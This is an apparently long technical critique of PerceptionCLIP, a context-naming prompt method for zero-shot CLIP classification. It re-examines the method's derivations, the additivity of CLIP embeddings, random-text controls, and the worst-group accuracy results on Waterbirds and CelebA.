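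At temperature 1 with ClassAttr, there is no need to infer the context separately. Write $E(y,a)$ for $e^{\lambda s(y,a;x)}$. The quantity to be maximised is then

$$\sum_{a}\underbrace{\frac{E(y,a)}{\sum_{y'}E(y',a)}}_{\text{class within the context}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{y'}E(y',a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{y'}E(y',a')}}_{\text{probability of the context}}=\frac{\sum_{a}E(y,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{y'}E(y',a')}.$$

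The sum over the classes in context $a$ appears once below the line and once above it, so it cancels. What remains below the line is the same for every class and cannot affect which one wins. The rule is therefore

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_{a}e^{\lambda s(y,a;x)}.$$

In the table of exponentials, this means comparing the row sums. The landbird row sums to 1.007 and the waterbird row to 0.752. Dividing each by the total of 1.759 gives 0.57 and 0.43, the same as before. At any other temperature, the two sums over the classes differ, so they do not cancel. They don't cancel with PureAttr either, because its context probabilities come from other texts.

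In the code that An and colleagues released, the example commands for Waterbirds run the two-step program with temperature 1. The derivation implies that those runs give the same answers as the single sum. The program reports a background for each image, but inferring it separately doesn't affect how the program classifies the bird.

The single sum behaves like a mix of the group prompt rule and the averaging rule. Exponentials magnify differences, so the largest term tends to dominate, and the answer is usually the one the group prompt rule would give. A class that loses under that rule can win under the sum only if several of its texts score close to the best text overall. With two contexts, a class's sum is at most twice its largest term, so at $\lambda=100$ the class's best text must score within $\ln 2/100$, or about 0.007 in cosine similarity, of the overall best. With eleven contexts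 the limit is about 0.024. If $\lambda$ were very small, the exponentials would be almost linear, and the sum would rank the classes as the averaging rule does.

An and colleagues also use the single sum to explain why CLIP's 80 templates help. They regard the templates as a haphazard selection of contexts (a bad photo, a sculpture) and argue that summing over them implicitly infers the context. The two methods are related but not equivalent, contrary to their claim, because the template ensemble averages embeddings while the single sum adds exponentiated scores. For the waterbird on land, averaging returns waterbird and the single sum returns landbird with the same four texts.

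Keeping the steps separate still has two practical advantages. A user can see which context the program inferred, and can overrule it. Someone who knows that a camera stands in a forest could set the probability of land to 1, which is the same as conditioning on the known context. (In the example that would be a mistake.)

### Where the list of contexts comes from

PerceptionCLIP infers how probable each context is from a list it is given. An and colleagues wrote these lists by hand for the datasets with known spurious cues. The short list for Waterbirds has "on land" and "on water". The long list adds nine more, including "in forest", "on street", "on grass", "in sky" and "on beach". For CelebA, the attributes are gender (female or male), age (young or old) and race, which is described by skin colour except for the value "asian".

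Only one of the eleven entries in the long Waterbirds list names water, so as the temperature rises, the weight of "on water" approaches one eleventh, compared with one half for the short list. If the other ten entries all scored like "on land" in the example, the weight of "on water" would never exceed about 0.09. The waterbird needs about 0.19 to win, so no temperature above 1 would correct the answer. In practice, the other entries evidently do not all score like "on land", because the long list gave better worst-group accuracy than the short one on three of four backbones.

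Writing such lists is laborious for an unfamiliar dataset, so An and colleagues partly automated it with the language model GPT-4. To try this on EuroSAT's satellite images, they searched LAION-400M, the public collection of captioned images, for similar pictures and sampled about 200 of the captions. They gave GPT-4 these captions and the class names, and asked for at most five attributes with at most three values each. Each attribute also needed an empty value, because people often don't mention the context.

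The attributes GPT-4 proposed for EuroSAT were the image's source ("NASA", "Google Maps"), its type ("aerial", "map"), geographical features, natural phenomena and types of structure. Using them with a temperature of 5 raised accuracy from 51.44% to 59.20%, almost the same as the 59.23% reached with hand-written attributes.

Some of the proposals were poor, as An and colleagues acknowledge. One geographical feature was "ul.", apparently an abbreviation for "street" in Slavic addresses. The types of structure included "residential" and "commercial", which overlap with the classes for residential and commercial buildings, even though the instructions had forbidden such overlaps. A text like "a photo of a river, residential" therefore describes two classes at once. Accuracy hardly suffered, which suggests that the gain on this dataset doesn't depend on a particularly well-chosen list.

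People can also pick attributes that overlap with the class. For Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, one of the hand-picked attributes is the species. The method's causal assumption requires attributes to be independent of the class, but a pet's breed determines its species. Naming the species is therefore closer to describing the class than the context.

### What it costs to run

Extra phrasings make the one-time computation of the text embeddings take longer but don't increase storage, because the program keeps only the average of their embeddings. Each extra attribute, however, multiplies the number of stored vectors.

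The best result on ImageNet used three attributes. If these were the three that did best individually (condition, quality and background, with 4, 9 and 4 values), the program stored 144 vectors for each of the 1,000 classes, or 144,000 in all, which is easily manageable. Combining all eleven attributes listed for ImageNet would take about 8.3 million vectors per class, or more than 8 billion overall.

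Classifying an image takes longer with more attributes, because the program has to compare the image with every stored vector. An and colleagues' statement that the number of attributes does not affect this time is therefore only approximately true. With 144,000 vectors, the comparisons take little time relative to running the image encoder, but with 8 billion they would take far longer. The averaging rule can merge the vectors of a class in advance, but PerceptionCLIP can't, because it exponentiates each score before adding.

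One remedy, which An and colleagues leave to future work, would be to keep only the few most likely contexts for each image. The waterbird example suggests that this is risky, because a program that kept only the most likely context would discard the texts about water and could not give the right answer.

### Gains in ordinary accuracy

Naming contexts also helps on datasets that weren't designed around a spurious cue. An and colleagues tested the ViT-B/16 backbone and, as a control, replaced the context descriptions with random strings of the same length. In the table, the baseline prompt for the ImageNet datasets and Places365 is "a photo of a {label}". EuroSAT and Oxford Pets each have a baseline prompt suited to the dataset, such as "a centered satellite photo of {label}" for EuroSAT.

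| Dataset | Starting prompt | With random strings | With contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.72 | 67.59 | 68.80 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.80 | 49.74 | 51.39 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.16 | 47.63 | 49.10 |
| EuroSAT | 54.94 | 53.58 | 59.23 |
| Places365 | 38.93 | 39.98 | 40.92 |
| Oxford Pets | 89.04 | 88.35 | 90.38 |

Contexts improved accuracy on every dataset, but part of the improvement doesn't depend on their meaning. On ImageNet, random strings raised accuracy by 0.87 points, compared with 2.08 for real contexts. Random strings produced half of the gain on ImageNet-Sketch and slightly more than half on Places365. EuroSAT and Oxford Pets provide stronger evidence that the words matter, because random strings lowered accuracy on both datasets while real contexts raised it.

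The ImageNet gain also shrinks to about half a point against a stronger baseline, CLIP's 80 templates, which reach 68.32% with the same backbone. Most of the attributes behind PerceptionCLIP's result describe the photograph or its subject in general terms, with values such as "blurry" and "weird". Background alone reached 67.98%, below the 80 templates, and adding a fourth attribute to the best three slightly lowered the accuracy, to 68.71%.

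## Why would naming the context reduce reliance on it?

An and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from CLIP's training captions, which often mention the setting as well as the subject. A prompt that names the right background resembles those captions more than a bare class name does, so it should match the image better. Every class's prompt contains the same background phrase, so the phrase can't favour one class over another, and the prediction depends on the object, such as a bird. The image embedding captures both object and background, and they think naming the background may reduce the background's influence and sharpen the match on the object.

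The explanation has a gap. If a phrase can't favour any class because it appears in every prompt, it may not change the answer at all.

### Why the context might cancel out

The argument that follows is a short derivation from the scoring formula, not a published theorem. Suppose that the embedding of every group prompt were exactly the sum of a vector $t_y$ for the class and a vector $b_a$ for the context. The score would then also be a sum:

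$$s(y,a;x)=\langle\phi_I(x),t_y\rangle+\langle\phi_I(x),b_a\rangle.$$

The second term is the same for every class, so conditioning on a known context, using the group prompt rule, and averaging would all pick the class with the largest $\langle\phi_I(x),t_y\rangle$. Trager and colleagues' theorem about additive embeddings already implied this. PerceptionCLIP would also pick that class, however it weights the contexts, because the probability of a class within a context would be the same in every context.

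A class-only prompt can be treated as a prompt with an empty context phrase. If its embedding is also a sum, $t_y+b_\varnothing$, then it leads to the same prediction as the prompts that name a context.

Raising both scores equally does not correct the error in the earlier example of a duck in a forest. The duck scored 0.23 as a waterbird and 0.25 as a landbird because the forest raised the landbird score by 0.04 more than the waterbird score. If adding "in a forest" to both prompts raises each score by 0.05, the scores become 0.28 and 0.30, and the answer is still landbird. The effect of the added words cancels, but the forest in the picture still matches "landbird" better than "waterbird", which caused the error.

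### Two ways to escape the cancellation

Naming the context can therefore help only if real embeddings depart from a plain sum. One departure is certain, because CLIP scales every text embedding to length 1. The score becomes

$$s(y,a;x)=\frac{\langle\phi_I(x),t_y\rangle+\langle\phi_I(x),b_a\rangle}{\lVert t_y+b_a\rVert}.$$

The context still adds the same amount for every class, but the program now divides each sum by its length, which differs between classes. "Landbird" and "on land" presumably point in more similar directions than "waterbird" and "on land" do, so their sum is longer and the division shrinks it more.

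For an invented example, take a waterbird on land that scores 0.265 as a landbird, 0.260 as a waterbird and 0.26 for the words "on land". Let all the vectors have length 1, and let "on land" have a cosine of 0.70 with "landbird" and 0.66 with "waterbird". The two group prompts then score

$$\frac{0.265+0.26}{\sqrt{2+2(0.70)}}\approx 0.2847\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.260+0.26}{\sqrt{2+2(0.66)}}\approx 0.2854,$$

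and the waterbird wins by a hair. The correction is crude, though. It amounts to a handicap of about 0.006 for "landbird" whenever the prompt mentions land, so it would also turn a real landbird with a lead of 0.005 into an error.

The other possible departure is that the words interact, so "on land" changes the embedding differently depending on which bird it follows. This adds a term $\langle\phi_I(x),r_{y,a}\rangle$ specific to each pair of bird and background. An and colleagues' explanation seems to need an interaction in which "on land" displaces water already implied by the waterbird's prompt. The text "a photo of a waterbird" probably does imply some water, since captions that mention waterbirds so often accompany pictures of water. If "on land" displaced it, the waterbird prompt's score on a forest picture would rise a lot, while the landbird prompt's score would hardly change because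 that prompt already implied land.

But an interaction can also make things worse. In the earlier table for an image of a waterbird on land, the landbird and waterbird prompts score 28.0 and 27.6 with "on land", and 23.0 and 25.5 with "on water". The additive part favours the waterbird by 1.05 in both contexts. When the text mentions land, the interaction favours the landbird by 1.45, perhaps because "landbird" and "on land" often occur together. This outweighs the additive part, so naming the true background gives the wrong answer.

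### How close to additive are CLIP's text embeddings?

Zaazou and Thomas tested text encoders on 5,000 object-scene word pairs, such as "bird" and "swamp". They embedded "a photo of a bird", "a photo of a swamp" and the joint text "a photo of a bird, swamp", then measured the cosine between the joint embedding and the sum of the other two. For comparison, they included Word2Vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word, and BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend on the surrounding words.

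| Text encoder | Cosine between the two single-word texts | Cosine between the joint text and the sum | Same cosine if one word had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Zaazou and Thomas conclude that the text encoders of vision-language models behave much like Word2Vec, which adds words up. That conclusion looks too strong given the last column, which is calculated from the first. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ each have a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with their sum. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the joint text would therefore have a cosine of 0.90 with the sum even if adding "swamp" had left the embedding of "a photo of a bird" unchanged. The measured cosine is clearly above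 this baseline only for Word2Vec.

Trager and colleagues' measurements are more informative because they searched for the best-fitting additive set of vectors. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 to embed prompts combining 245 objects with 115 adjectives. The average squared distance between two prompts was 0.78, and the distance from a prompt to its best additive approximation was 0.23. Additivity therefore captures much of the structure, but a good deal remains unexplained. Combining the embeddings of separate texts for the object and the adjective gave a worse fit, 0.43. The class vector derived from a set of group prompts therefore differs from the embedding of the class-only prompt, and the two can lead to different predictions.

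They also found that embeddings of texts with repeated words look roughly additive even in an untrained encoder, so some of the additivity comes from shared wording and doesn't show that the encoder has learned to separate meanings. Additivity was weaker for sets of phrases that included idioms such as "cold shoulder", where one word changes the meaning of the other.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect an image's embedding to be a sum of the embeddings of its objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised model that places images and texts on a sphere and compares them by cosine. An image of two objects should be close to the text for each object and far from the texts for all others, and the best position for it is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, scaled to length 1. If an attribute only nudges an object's embedding towards the word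 for that attribute, a red car with a black ball gets the same embedding as a black car with a red ball, because both sums have the same parts, regardless of which colour belongs to which object.

Real CLIP models come close to this on one benchmark of such pairings, where ViT-B/32 scored 22.2% and ViT-B/16 scored 20.2%, while guessing would score 25%. On two other attribute benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%, they scored between 61% and 71%, so they retain some information about which words are paired.

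An and colleagues suggest that joining phrases with commas works because CLIP treats a text like a bag of words, ignoring order and grammar. This fits poorly with their own explanation, because if the bag of words is a plain sum, it can match the scene well without that match helping CLIP choose the bird.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because class scores are often so close that even a small interaction can change many answers. In the example above, the waterbird scored only 0.005 lower, while a unit-length embedding with a cosine of 0.90 to the plain sum still has a component of length 0.44 at right angles to it.

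Trager and colleagues' averaging rule raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 64.6%. If all the embeddings, including those of the class-only prompts, were plain sums, the rule would have left accuracy unchanged. This improvement can't come from matching the prompt to the scene, because the rule is the same for every picture and uses no information about its background.

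### Thirteen altered versions of ImageNet

To test whether the *right* context helps, An and colleagues applied the 13 alterations from their inference test to all the ImageNet test images, strongly enough to be obvious. They then compared prompts that named only the class with prompts that added a correct, wrong or random phrase. For an upside-down picture, these phrases were "upside-down", "upright" and a string like "iaYo5n0Dli7".

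| Alteration | Class-only accuracy | Gain with random characters | Gain with wrong phrase | Gain with correct phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 37.61 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Snow | 33.09 | −0.15 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Noise | 14.16 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.50 |
| Upside down | 51.17 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| JPEG damage | 33.67 | 1.13 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| Elastic distortion | 48.66 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Brightness | 60.81 | 1.23 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
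| Average of all 13 | | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.16 |

(The printed average for the correct phrase is 1.16, but the 13 individual gains average 1.19.)

The gain of 1.16 points overstates the value of naming the context. The class-only condition used one prompt per class, while each of the other conditions averaged three, including the class-only prompt. Averaging several prompts often improves accuracy whatever they describe, as it does with CLIP's 80 templates, and this presumably explains much of the gain from false or meaningless phrases.

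Comparing correct with wrong phrases is fairer, since both conditions averaged three prompts in ordinary English. Correct phrases did better for all 13 alterations, by 0.62 points on average. They also beat random characters for 12 of the 13 (all but brightness), by 0.55 points on average. The 13 tests aren't independent, because they used the same photographs, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance. So about half of the gain depends on the phrase being true.

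The difference between correct and wrong phrases was largest for fog, at 1.31 points. Fog was also the alteration CLIP detected most easily, which fits the idea that a phrase helps when the model can match it to something in the picture.

An and colleagues also altered images in two ways at once, and the results show the cancellation. For pictures that were upside down with inverted colours, the correct phrases raised the average similarity of the true class from 0.254 to 0.303, which is much more than the usual lead of one class over another. Accuracy rose only from 19.44% to 21.32%, so the similarity of the wrong classes must have risen by most of the same amount. Random characters raised accuracy to 20.88%, about three quarters of the gain from the correct phrases. For greyscale pictures with elastic distortion, accuracy was 29.79% with class-only prompts, 30.49% with random characters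 and 30.59% with the correct phrases, so the meaning of the words added almost nothing.

### Random words that work as well as descriptions

Random text had already performed as well as meaningful descriptions in tests of a related method, which adds class descriptions written by GPT-3 to prompts, such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced these descriptions with random words and characters, as in "a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m", and averaged the scores of 30 such prompts per class. Over eight datasets with the ViT-B/32 backbone, class-only prompts averaged 57.34%, GPT-3's descriptions 58.56% and random text 58.57%.

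Further tests suggest that averaging caused most of the improvement. Using each class's best-matching description instead of the average lowered accuracy on 11 datasets from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below class-only prompts. The group prompt rule also relies on the single best-matching text. Adding random noise directly to the class embeddings didn't help, so the variation has to pass through the text encoder. Nonsense shared by all classes did no harm, but the words still mattered. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of descriptions between classes, so that false descriptions favoured the wrong class, average accuracy over the eight datasets fell to 55.03%.

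Their experiments with broad categories are more relevant to context. They put one word for the whole dataset in front of every class name, as in "a photo of a breed: a boxer". On Oxford Pets, "breed" raised accuracy from 85.06% to 86.73%, and "place" lowered it to 79.91%, so a shared word can change which class wins. If a prompt's embedding were just the sum of its words' embeddings, the shared word would cancel out. It may instead interact with the class name or change the embedding's scale.

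Roth and colleagues attribute the gains to clearing up ambiguous names. For example, "breed" makes clear that a boxer is a dog. This is a real effect of meaning, but it differs from the one An and colleagues propose, and "waterbird" is not ambiguous in this way. The effect of meaning is also erratic. On EuroSAT's satellite images, the category "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%, but the irrelevant category "food" raised it almost as much, to 47.81%.

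An and colleagues reply that in their own tests random text gives only about half the benefit of true context, so the rest must come from using the context properly. They also cite the results with broad categories as support, because those words describe no particular class. They suggest that random text may help because it acts as a form of augmentation, or because the extra tokens let the network do more computation.

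The full comparison of PerceptionCLIP with random strings covers 11 datasets, and "half" is a fair summary of it. Random strings lowered accuracy on EuroSAT and Oxford Pets. On the other nine datasets, they produced between 22% (Flowers102, a dataset of flower species) and 54% (ImageNet-A) of the gain from real contexts. The EuroSAT result deserves less weight because "food" did well on the same kind of images and accuracy varied a lot between sets of random strings.

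Meaning probably accounts for half of the gain or somewhat more. This estimate may be slightly high, because An and colleagues report PerceptionCLIP's results with the attributes and temperature that worked best. It also applies only to ordinary accuracy, because they didn't repeat the random-string test for worst-group accuracy, where the harm from relying on the background shows up.

### Does the bird matter more to the score?

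An effect of meaning could still come from somewhere other than reduced reliance on the background. For evidence on that point, An and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the image regions to which a network's output is sensitive. The program chooses an output $p$ and a layer of the network, where each patch $i$ of the image has activations $A_{ik}$ in many channels $k$. It computes how much $p$ would change if each activation rose slightly, and averages this over the $N$ patches to give each channel a weight. The brightness of a patch is its weighted sum of activations, with negative sums set to zero:

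$$w_k=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{\partial p}{\partial A_{ik}},\qquad L_i=\max\Big(0,\sum_k w_kA_{ik}\Big).$$

For $p$, they took the probability of the correct class when every class's prompt names the same background. They ran this on the Waterbirds test images with ViT-B/32, and used Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects, to separate the bird from its surroundings. They then compared the average brightness inside and outside the outline, as percentages that add up to 100.

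| Prompt | Bird | Background |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 62.8 | 37.2 |
| Wrong background | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| Random characters | 62.3 | 37.7 |
| Correct background | 66.3 | 33.7 |

These percentages compare average brightness per pixel, so the size of the bird doesn't affect them, and 50% would mean the bird and background were equally bright. The bird was about 1.7 times as bright as the background when the prompt named no context, and nearly twice as bright when it named the correct one.

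This change is stronger evidence than its small size would suggest, because the percentages would not change at all if the context simply added the same amount to both class scores. With two classes, the gradient of $p$ is a positive number times the gradient of the difference between the two scores. If the context cancels from that difference, the heatmap keeps the same pattern whatever the prompt says about the background, and converting brightness to percentages removes any change in overall scale. Wrong and random phrases left the percentages almost unchanged. Only the true background shifted them towards the bird, as An and colleagues' explanation predicts.

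But heatmaps are limited evidence. By the late layers of a vision transformer, each patch has exchanged information with all the others, so activity over the water may partly encode the bird. Kang and colleagues note reports that CLIP's attention maps, a different kind of heatmap, can look inverted, with the object dark and the background bright. A gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations, which may differ from how it responds when a lake replaces a forest. An and colleagues give no margin of error for the 3.5-point shift and don't link it to how many birds were classified correctly.

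Intervening on the background is more direct. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed background concepts from CLIP's image embeddings and reported a 22.6% increase in worst-group accuracy on a dataset with spurious cues. This confirms that the background part of the embedding causes errors, but naming the background in a prompt doesn't change the image embedding. The equivalent test for prompts would be to paste one bird onto many scenes, name each scene correctly in the prompt, and count how often the predicted class changes.

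## How much does PerceptionCLIP change worst-group accuracy on different backbones?

Worst-group accuracy is a more direct test than a heatmap because it measures how often CLIP classifies birds correctly. With a long list of backgrounds, PerceptionCLIP raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13 to 20 points on all four CLIP backbones that An and colleagues tested. When the list contained only "on land" and "on water", the method clearly helped one backbone and hurt another. The effects on CelebA were mostly smaller.

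### Results on Waterbirds

The long list has eleven entries. Averages in this table are rounded to whole numbers.

| Backbone | Class-only: worst group | Average | Land/water: worst group | Average | Eleven backgrounds: worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 16.07 | 90 | 16.07 | 89 | 35.71 | 90 |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.28 | 87 | 66.07 | 90 | 60.33 | 79 |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.79 | 87 | 16.07 | 83 | 41.07 | 86 |
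| ViT-L/14 | 44.64 | 91 | 44.94 | 86 | 61.12 | 88 |

The short list left worst-group accuracy unchanged on RN50 and almost unchanged on ViT-L/14. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.7 points on ViT-B/16 and raised it by 18.8 points on ViT-B/32. Average accuracy also rose on ViT-B/32, which happened in no other Waterbirds result. There is no trend with backbone size. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 differ only in how finely they divide the image, yet the short list had opposite effects on them.

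The long list was more reliable, but worst-group accuracy on the birds was still below the 50% expected from random guessing with both RN50 and ViT-B/16.

An and colleagues also report the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which can be misleading. On ViT-B/32, the short list is 5.7 points more accurate than the long list in the worst group and 11.2 points more accurate on average. The long list still has the smaller gap, 18.28 points against 23.73, but only because its average fell so far. That average, 78.60%, is barely above the 76.8% accuracy of answering "landbird" for every image.

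### Results on CelebA

The class-only prompts for hair colour were "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair" and "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair". PerceptionCLIP then added gender, age and race in turn.

| Backbone | Measure | Class-only | Gender | Gender and age | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | Worst group | 73.87 | 80.44 | 84.98 | 82.51 |
| | Average | 81.05 | 85.10 | 87.71 | 85.55 |
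| ViT-B/32 | Worst group | 75.82 | 76.70 | 78.06 | 75.94 |
| | Average | 80.73 | 79.89 | 82.82 | 82.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | Worst group | 62.01 | 65.13 | 65.52 | 69.18 |
| | Average | 75.16 | 75.27 | 75.81 | 77.17 |
| ViT-L/14 | Worst group | 77.36 | 74.31 | 79.06 | 80.84 |
| | Average | 86.98 | 80.30 | 82.26 | 83.04 |

Worst-group accuracy rose the most on RN50, by up to 11 points, and average accuracy rose too. ViT-B/32 hardly changed. On ViT-L/14, naming gender alone lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.36% to 74.31%, even though gender is the spurious cue the dataset is known for. Adding age and race raised worst-group accuracy above 77.36%, but average accuracy stayed about four points below its starting value.

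The gap is misleading here too. With gender alone, the gap on ViT-L/14 shrank from 9.61 to 5.99 points while both accuracies fell.

It also isn't obvious beforehand which list of attributes to use. Adding race to gender and age helped ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 but hurt RN50 and ViT-B/32. Finding this out requires images with known hair colour and gender.

### A worst group of 56 birds

An and colleagues ran these tests on the training splits of the two datasets. CLIP wasn't trained on either split, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense. But it makes the Waterbirds results much less precise, because the smallest training group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images. The RN50 figure of 16.07% means that 9 of those 56 images were classified correctly, and each additional correct image would add 1.8 points.

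An accuracy near 45% measured on 56 birds has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Comparing two prompts on the same birds is more precise, but small changes are still hard to interpret. On ViT-B/16, the short list lowered the number of correctly classified birds from 15 to 9, and the long list raised it to 23. If each list had changed 20 of the 56 answers at random (the true numbers are unpublished), a net change at least as large as the long list's 8 birds, in either direction, would happen about one time in nine. One at least as large as the short list's 6 would happen about one time in four. The rise on RN50, from 9 birds to 20, is harder to attribute to chance.

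Picking the best of four temperatures could also have inflated the results, but it probably made little difference on Waterbirds. An earlier version of the PerceptionCLIP paper used a temperature of 1 for these tests, and seven of the eight worst-group figures for PerceptionCLIP are the same in both versions. Only the figure for RN50 with the long list changed, from 18 birds to 20.

The claimed improvement has also changed over time. In the abstract of the 2023 workshop paper, An reported gains of 24.8 points in worst-group accuracy and 3.3 points in average accuracy, without naming the backbone. No result in the later table matches those gains. For the final method, An and colleagues highlight gains of 16.5 points on Waterbirds and 3.5 on CelebA, both on ViT-L/14 with the longest list of attributes.

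### Which group is worst?

The published tables give worst-group accuracy without naming the group. For Waterbirds, readers can work out which group it is, because each accuracy must be a whole number of correctly classified birds divided by the group's size. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

Take the class-only result for ViT-L/14, 44.64%. This is exactly 25 out of 56. The nearest possible values for landbirds on water are 44.57% and 45.11%, and for waterbirds on water 44.56% and 44.65%, so neither group fits. With the short list, the worst group scores 44.94%. Now 56 doesn't work, because 25 birds give 44.64% and 26 give 46.43%, but 475 out of 1,057 does. (Landbirds on land sometimes fit as well. They make up 73% of the images, though, so if they were the worst group, the average would be far lower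 than the published one.)

The same calculation gives one answer for every result in the Waterbirds table:

| Backbone | Class-only | Land/water | Eleven backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | Waterbirds on land, 9 of 56 | Waterbirds on land, 9 of 56 | Waterbirds on land, 20 of 56 |
| ViT-B/32 | Landbirds on water, 87 of 184 | Waterbirds on land, 37 of 56 | Landbirds on water, 111 of 184 |
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds on land, 15 of 56 | Waterbirds on land, 9 of 56 | Waterbirds on land, 23 of 56 |
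| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds on land, 25 of 56 | Waterbirds on water, 475 of 1,057 | Waterbirds on water, 646 of 1,057 |

On ViT-L/14, the short list changes the worst group from waterbirds on land to waterbirds on water, even though the water background ought to help. Worst-group accuracy is 44.64% before the change and 44.94% after, but the two figures are for different groups.

With class-only prompts, ViT-L/14 got 90.55% of the 4,795 images right and 453 wrong. Of those errors, 31 were waterbirds on land. Even if the other 422 were all waterbirds on water, CLIP got at least 635 of that group right, or 60%. With the short list it got 475, so naming land and water reduced the number of correct answers for waterbirds on water by at least 160.

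Nearly all the remaining errors disappeared. The short list produced 650 errors, 582 of them on waterbirds on water, so at most 68 of the 3,682 landbirds were wrong. The program had started to answer "landbird" too readily. In one sense it relied less on the background, because accuracy for waterbirds on water went from at least 15 points above that for waterbirds on land to slightly below it. But this happened because the program got many more waterbirds on water wrong, which is not the goal of a remedy for spurious cues.

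The long list did better. Its worst group was waterbirds on water, at 61.12%, so waterbirds on land must have scored at least that. This means at least 35 of the 56 waterbirds on land were classified correctly, up from 25 with class-only prompts. Accuracy on the original worst group thus rose by at least about 18 points, slightly more than the reported 16.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy. For waterbirds on water, the long list classified at most 11 more birds correctly than class-only prompts did, and it may have done worse.

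The worst group for ViT-B/32 with class-only prompts is instead landbirds on water, so the water leads it to call landbirds waterbirds. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition (2025)* reports each group's accuracy directly for several vision transformers with class-only prompts, and the worst group again depends on the backbone. One model classified 34.55% of landbirds on water and 59.03% of waterbirds on land correctly, while another classified 63.81% and 50.93% of the same groups correctly. A prompt that makes "waterbird" a more likely answer would help the second model's worst group and hurt the first's.

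On CelebA, the arithmetic can only test whether blond men, the smallest group, are the worst group, because the other groups are so large that almost any percentage fits. Of the sixteen worst-group figures in the table, only the class-only result for ViT-L/14 matches a whole number of blond men out of 1,387, which would be 1,073 classified correctly. In the other fifteen, CLIP must do worst on another group, whereas classifiers trained on CelebA struggle with blond men because they are rare in the dataset.

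That also helps explain the fall on ViT-L/14 when the prompts name only gender. No group scored below 74.31%, so the model misclassified at most 6,234 of the 24,267 blond people. The average accuracy implies about 32,066 total errors, so at least 25,832 were among people with dark hair. Class-only prompts produced only about 21,193 errors across both hair colors. Naming gender therefore made the model label at least 4,600 more dark-haired people as blond.

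### A re-test by another team

Lu and colleagues included PerceptionCLIP among the methods they compared with their own. They used three CLIP backbones on both datasets, and also tried ALIGN on Waterbirds. These are their worst-group accuracies:

| Model | Waterbirds: class-only | Waterbirds: PerceptionCLIP | CelebA: class-only | CelebA: PerceptionCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 35.36 | 48.21 | 69.69 | 80.22 |
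| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.37 | 59.78 | 78.89 | 76.46 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.93 | 54.12 | 73.35 | 78.70 |
| ALIGN | 47.50 | 31.60 | not tested | not tested |

The two Waterbirds columns seem to come from different images, so CLIP's gains of 13 to 22 points are probably a weaker replication than they look. Lu and colleagues don't say which split they used, but the whole-number check also works on their figures, and it shows that their class-only results for CLIP fit the test split and not the training split. Groups in the test split have 2,255 or 642 images, and the results match 227 of 642 for RN50, 933 of 2,255 for ViT-B/32 and 205 of 642 for ViT-L/14.

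By contrast, three of the PerceptionCLIP results match only the training split. The RN50 result is 27 of 56 training images, ViT-L/14 is 572 of 1,057 and ALIGN is 334 of 1,057, and no test group could produce any of these accuracies. The ViT-B/32 result fits both splits, as 110 of 184 training images or 1,348 of 2,255 test images. Lu and colleagues probably ran the released code unchanged. The example commands that An and colleagues give for Waterbirds are set to score the training images.

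The averages can't be compared because the splits don't match. RN50's average accuracy appears to rise from 80.64% to 91.51%, but landbirds on land, usually an easy group, make up 39% of the test split and 73% of the training split, so the average would probably have risen a good deal even with no change in method.

Worst-group accuracy is affected less, since the number of images in a group doesn't by itself make them harder to classify. The 18-point gain on ViT-B/32 is the most reliable, because the worst group after the change is landbirds on water whichever split the result came from, and the gain is well outside the margin of error even for 184 birds. On ViT-L/14, at least 31 of the 56 waterbirds on land (55%) must have been classified correctly, compared with 32% for the worst group with class-only prompts. Chance wouldn't easily produce that difference either. The 13-point gain on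 RN50 is weak evidence because it is about as large as the margin of error for 56 birds.

On each of the three CLIP backbones, the group that does worst under PerceptionCLIP in the re-test also did worst in An and colleagues' original test with eleven backgrounds. That group is waterbirds on land for RN50, landbirds on water for ViT-B/32 and waterbirds on water for ViT-L/14.

It isn't clear which background phrases Lu and colleagues used with PerceptionCLIP. They say in their set-up that they used each method's own context phrases on datasets where its authors had tested it. But in their appendix, they say they put their own phrases ("a photo with a water background" and the same for land) into every method except plain zero-shot classification.

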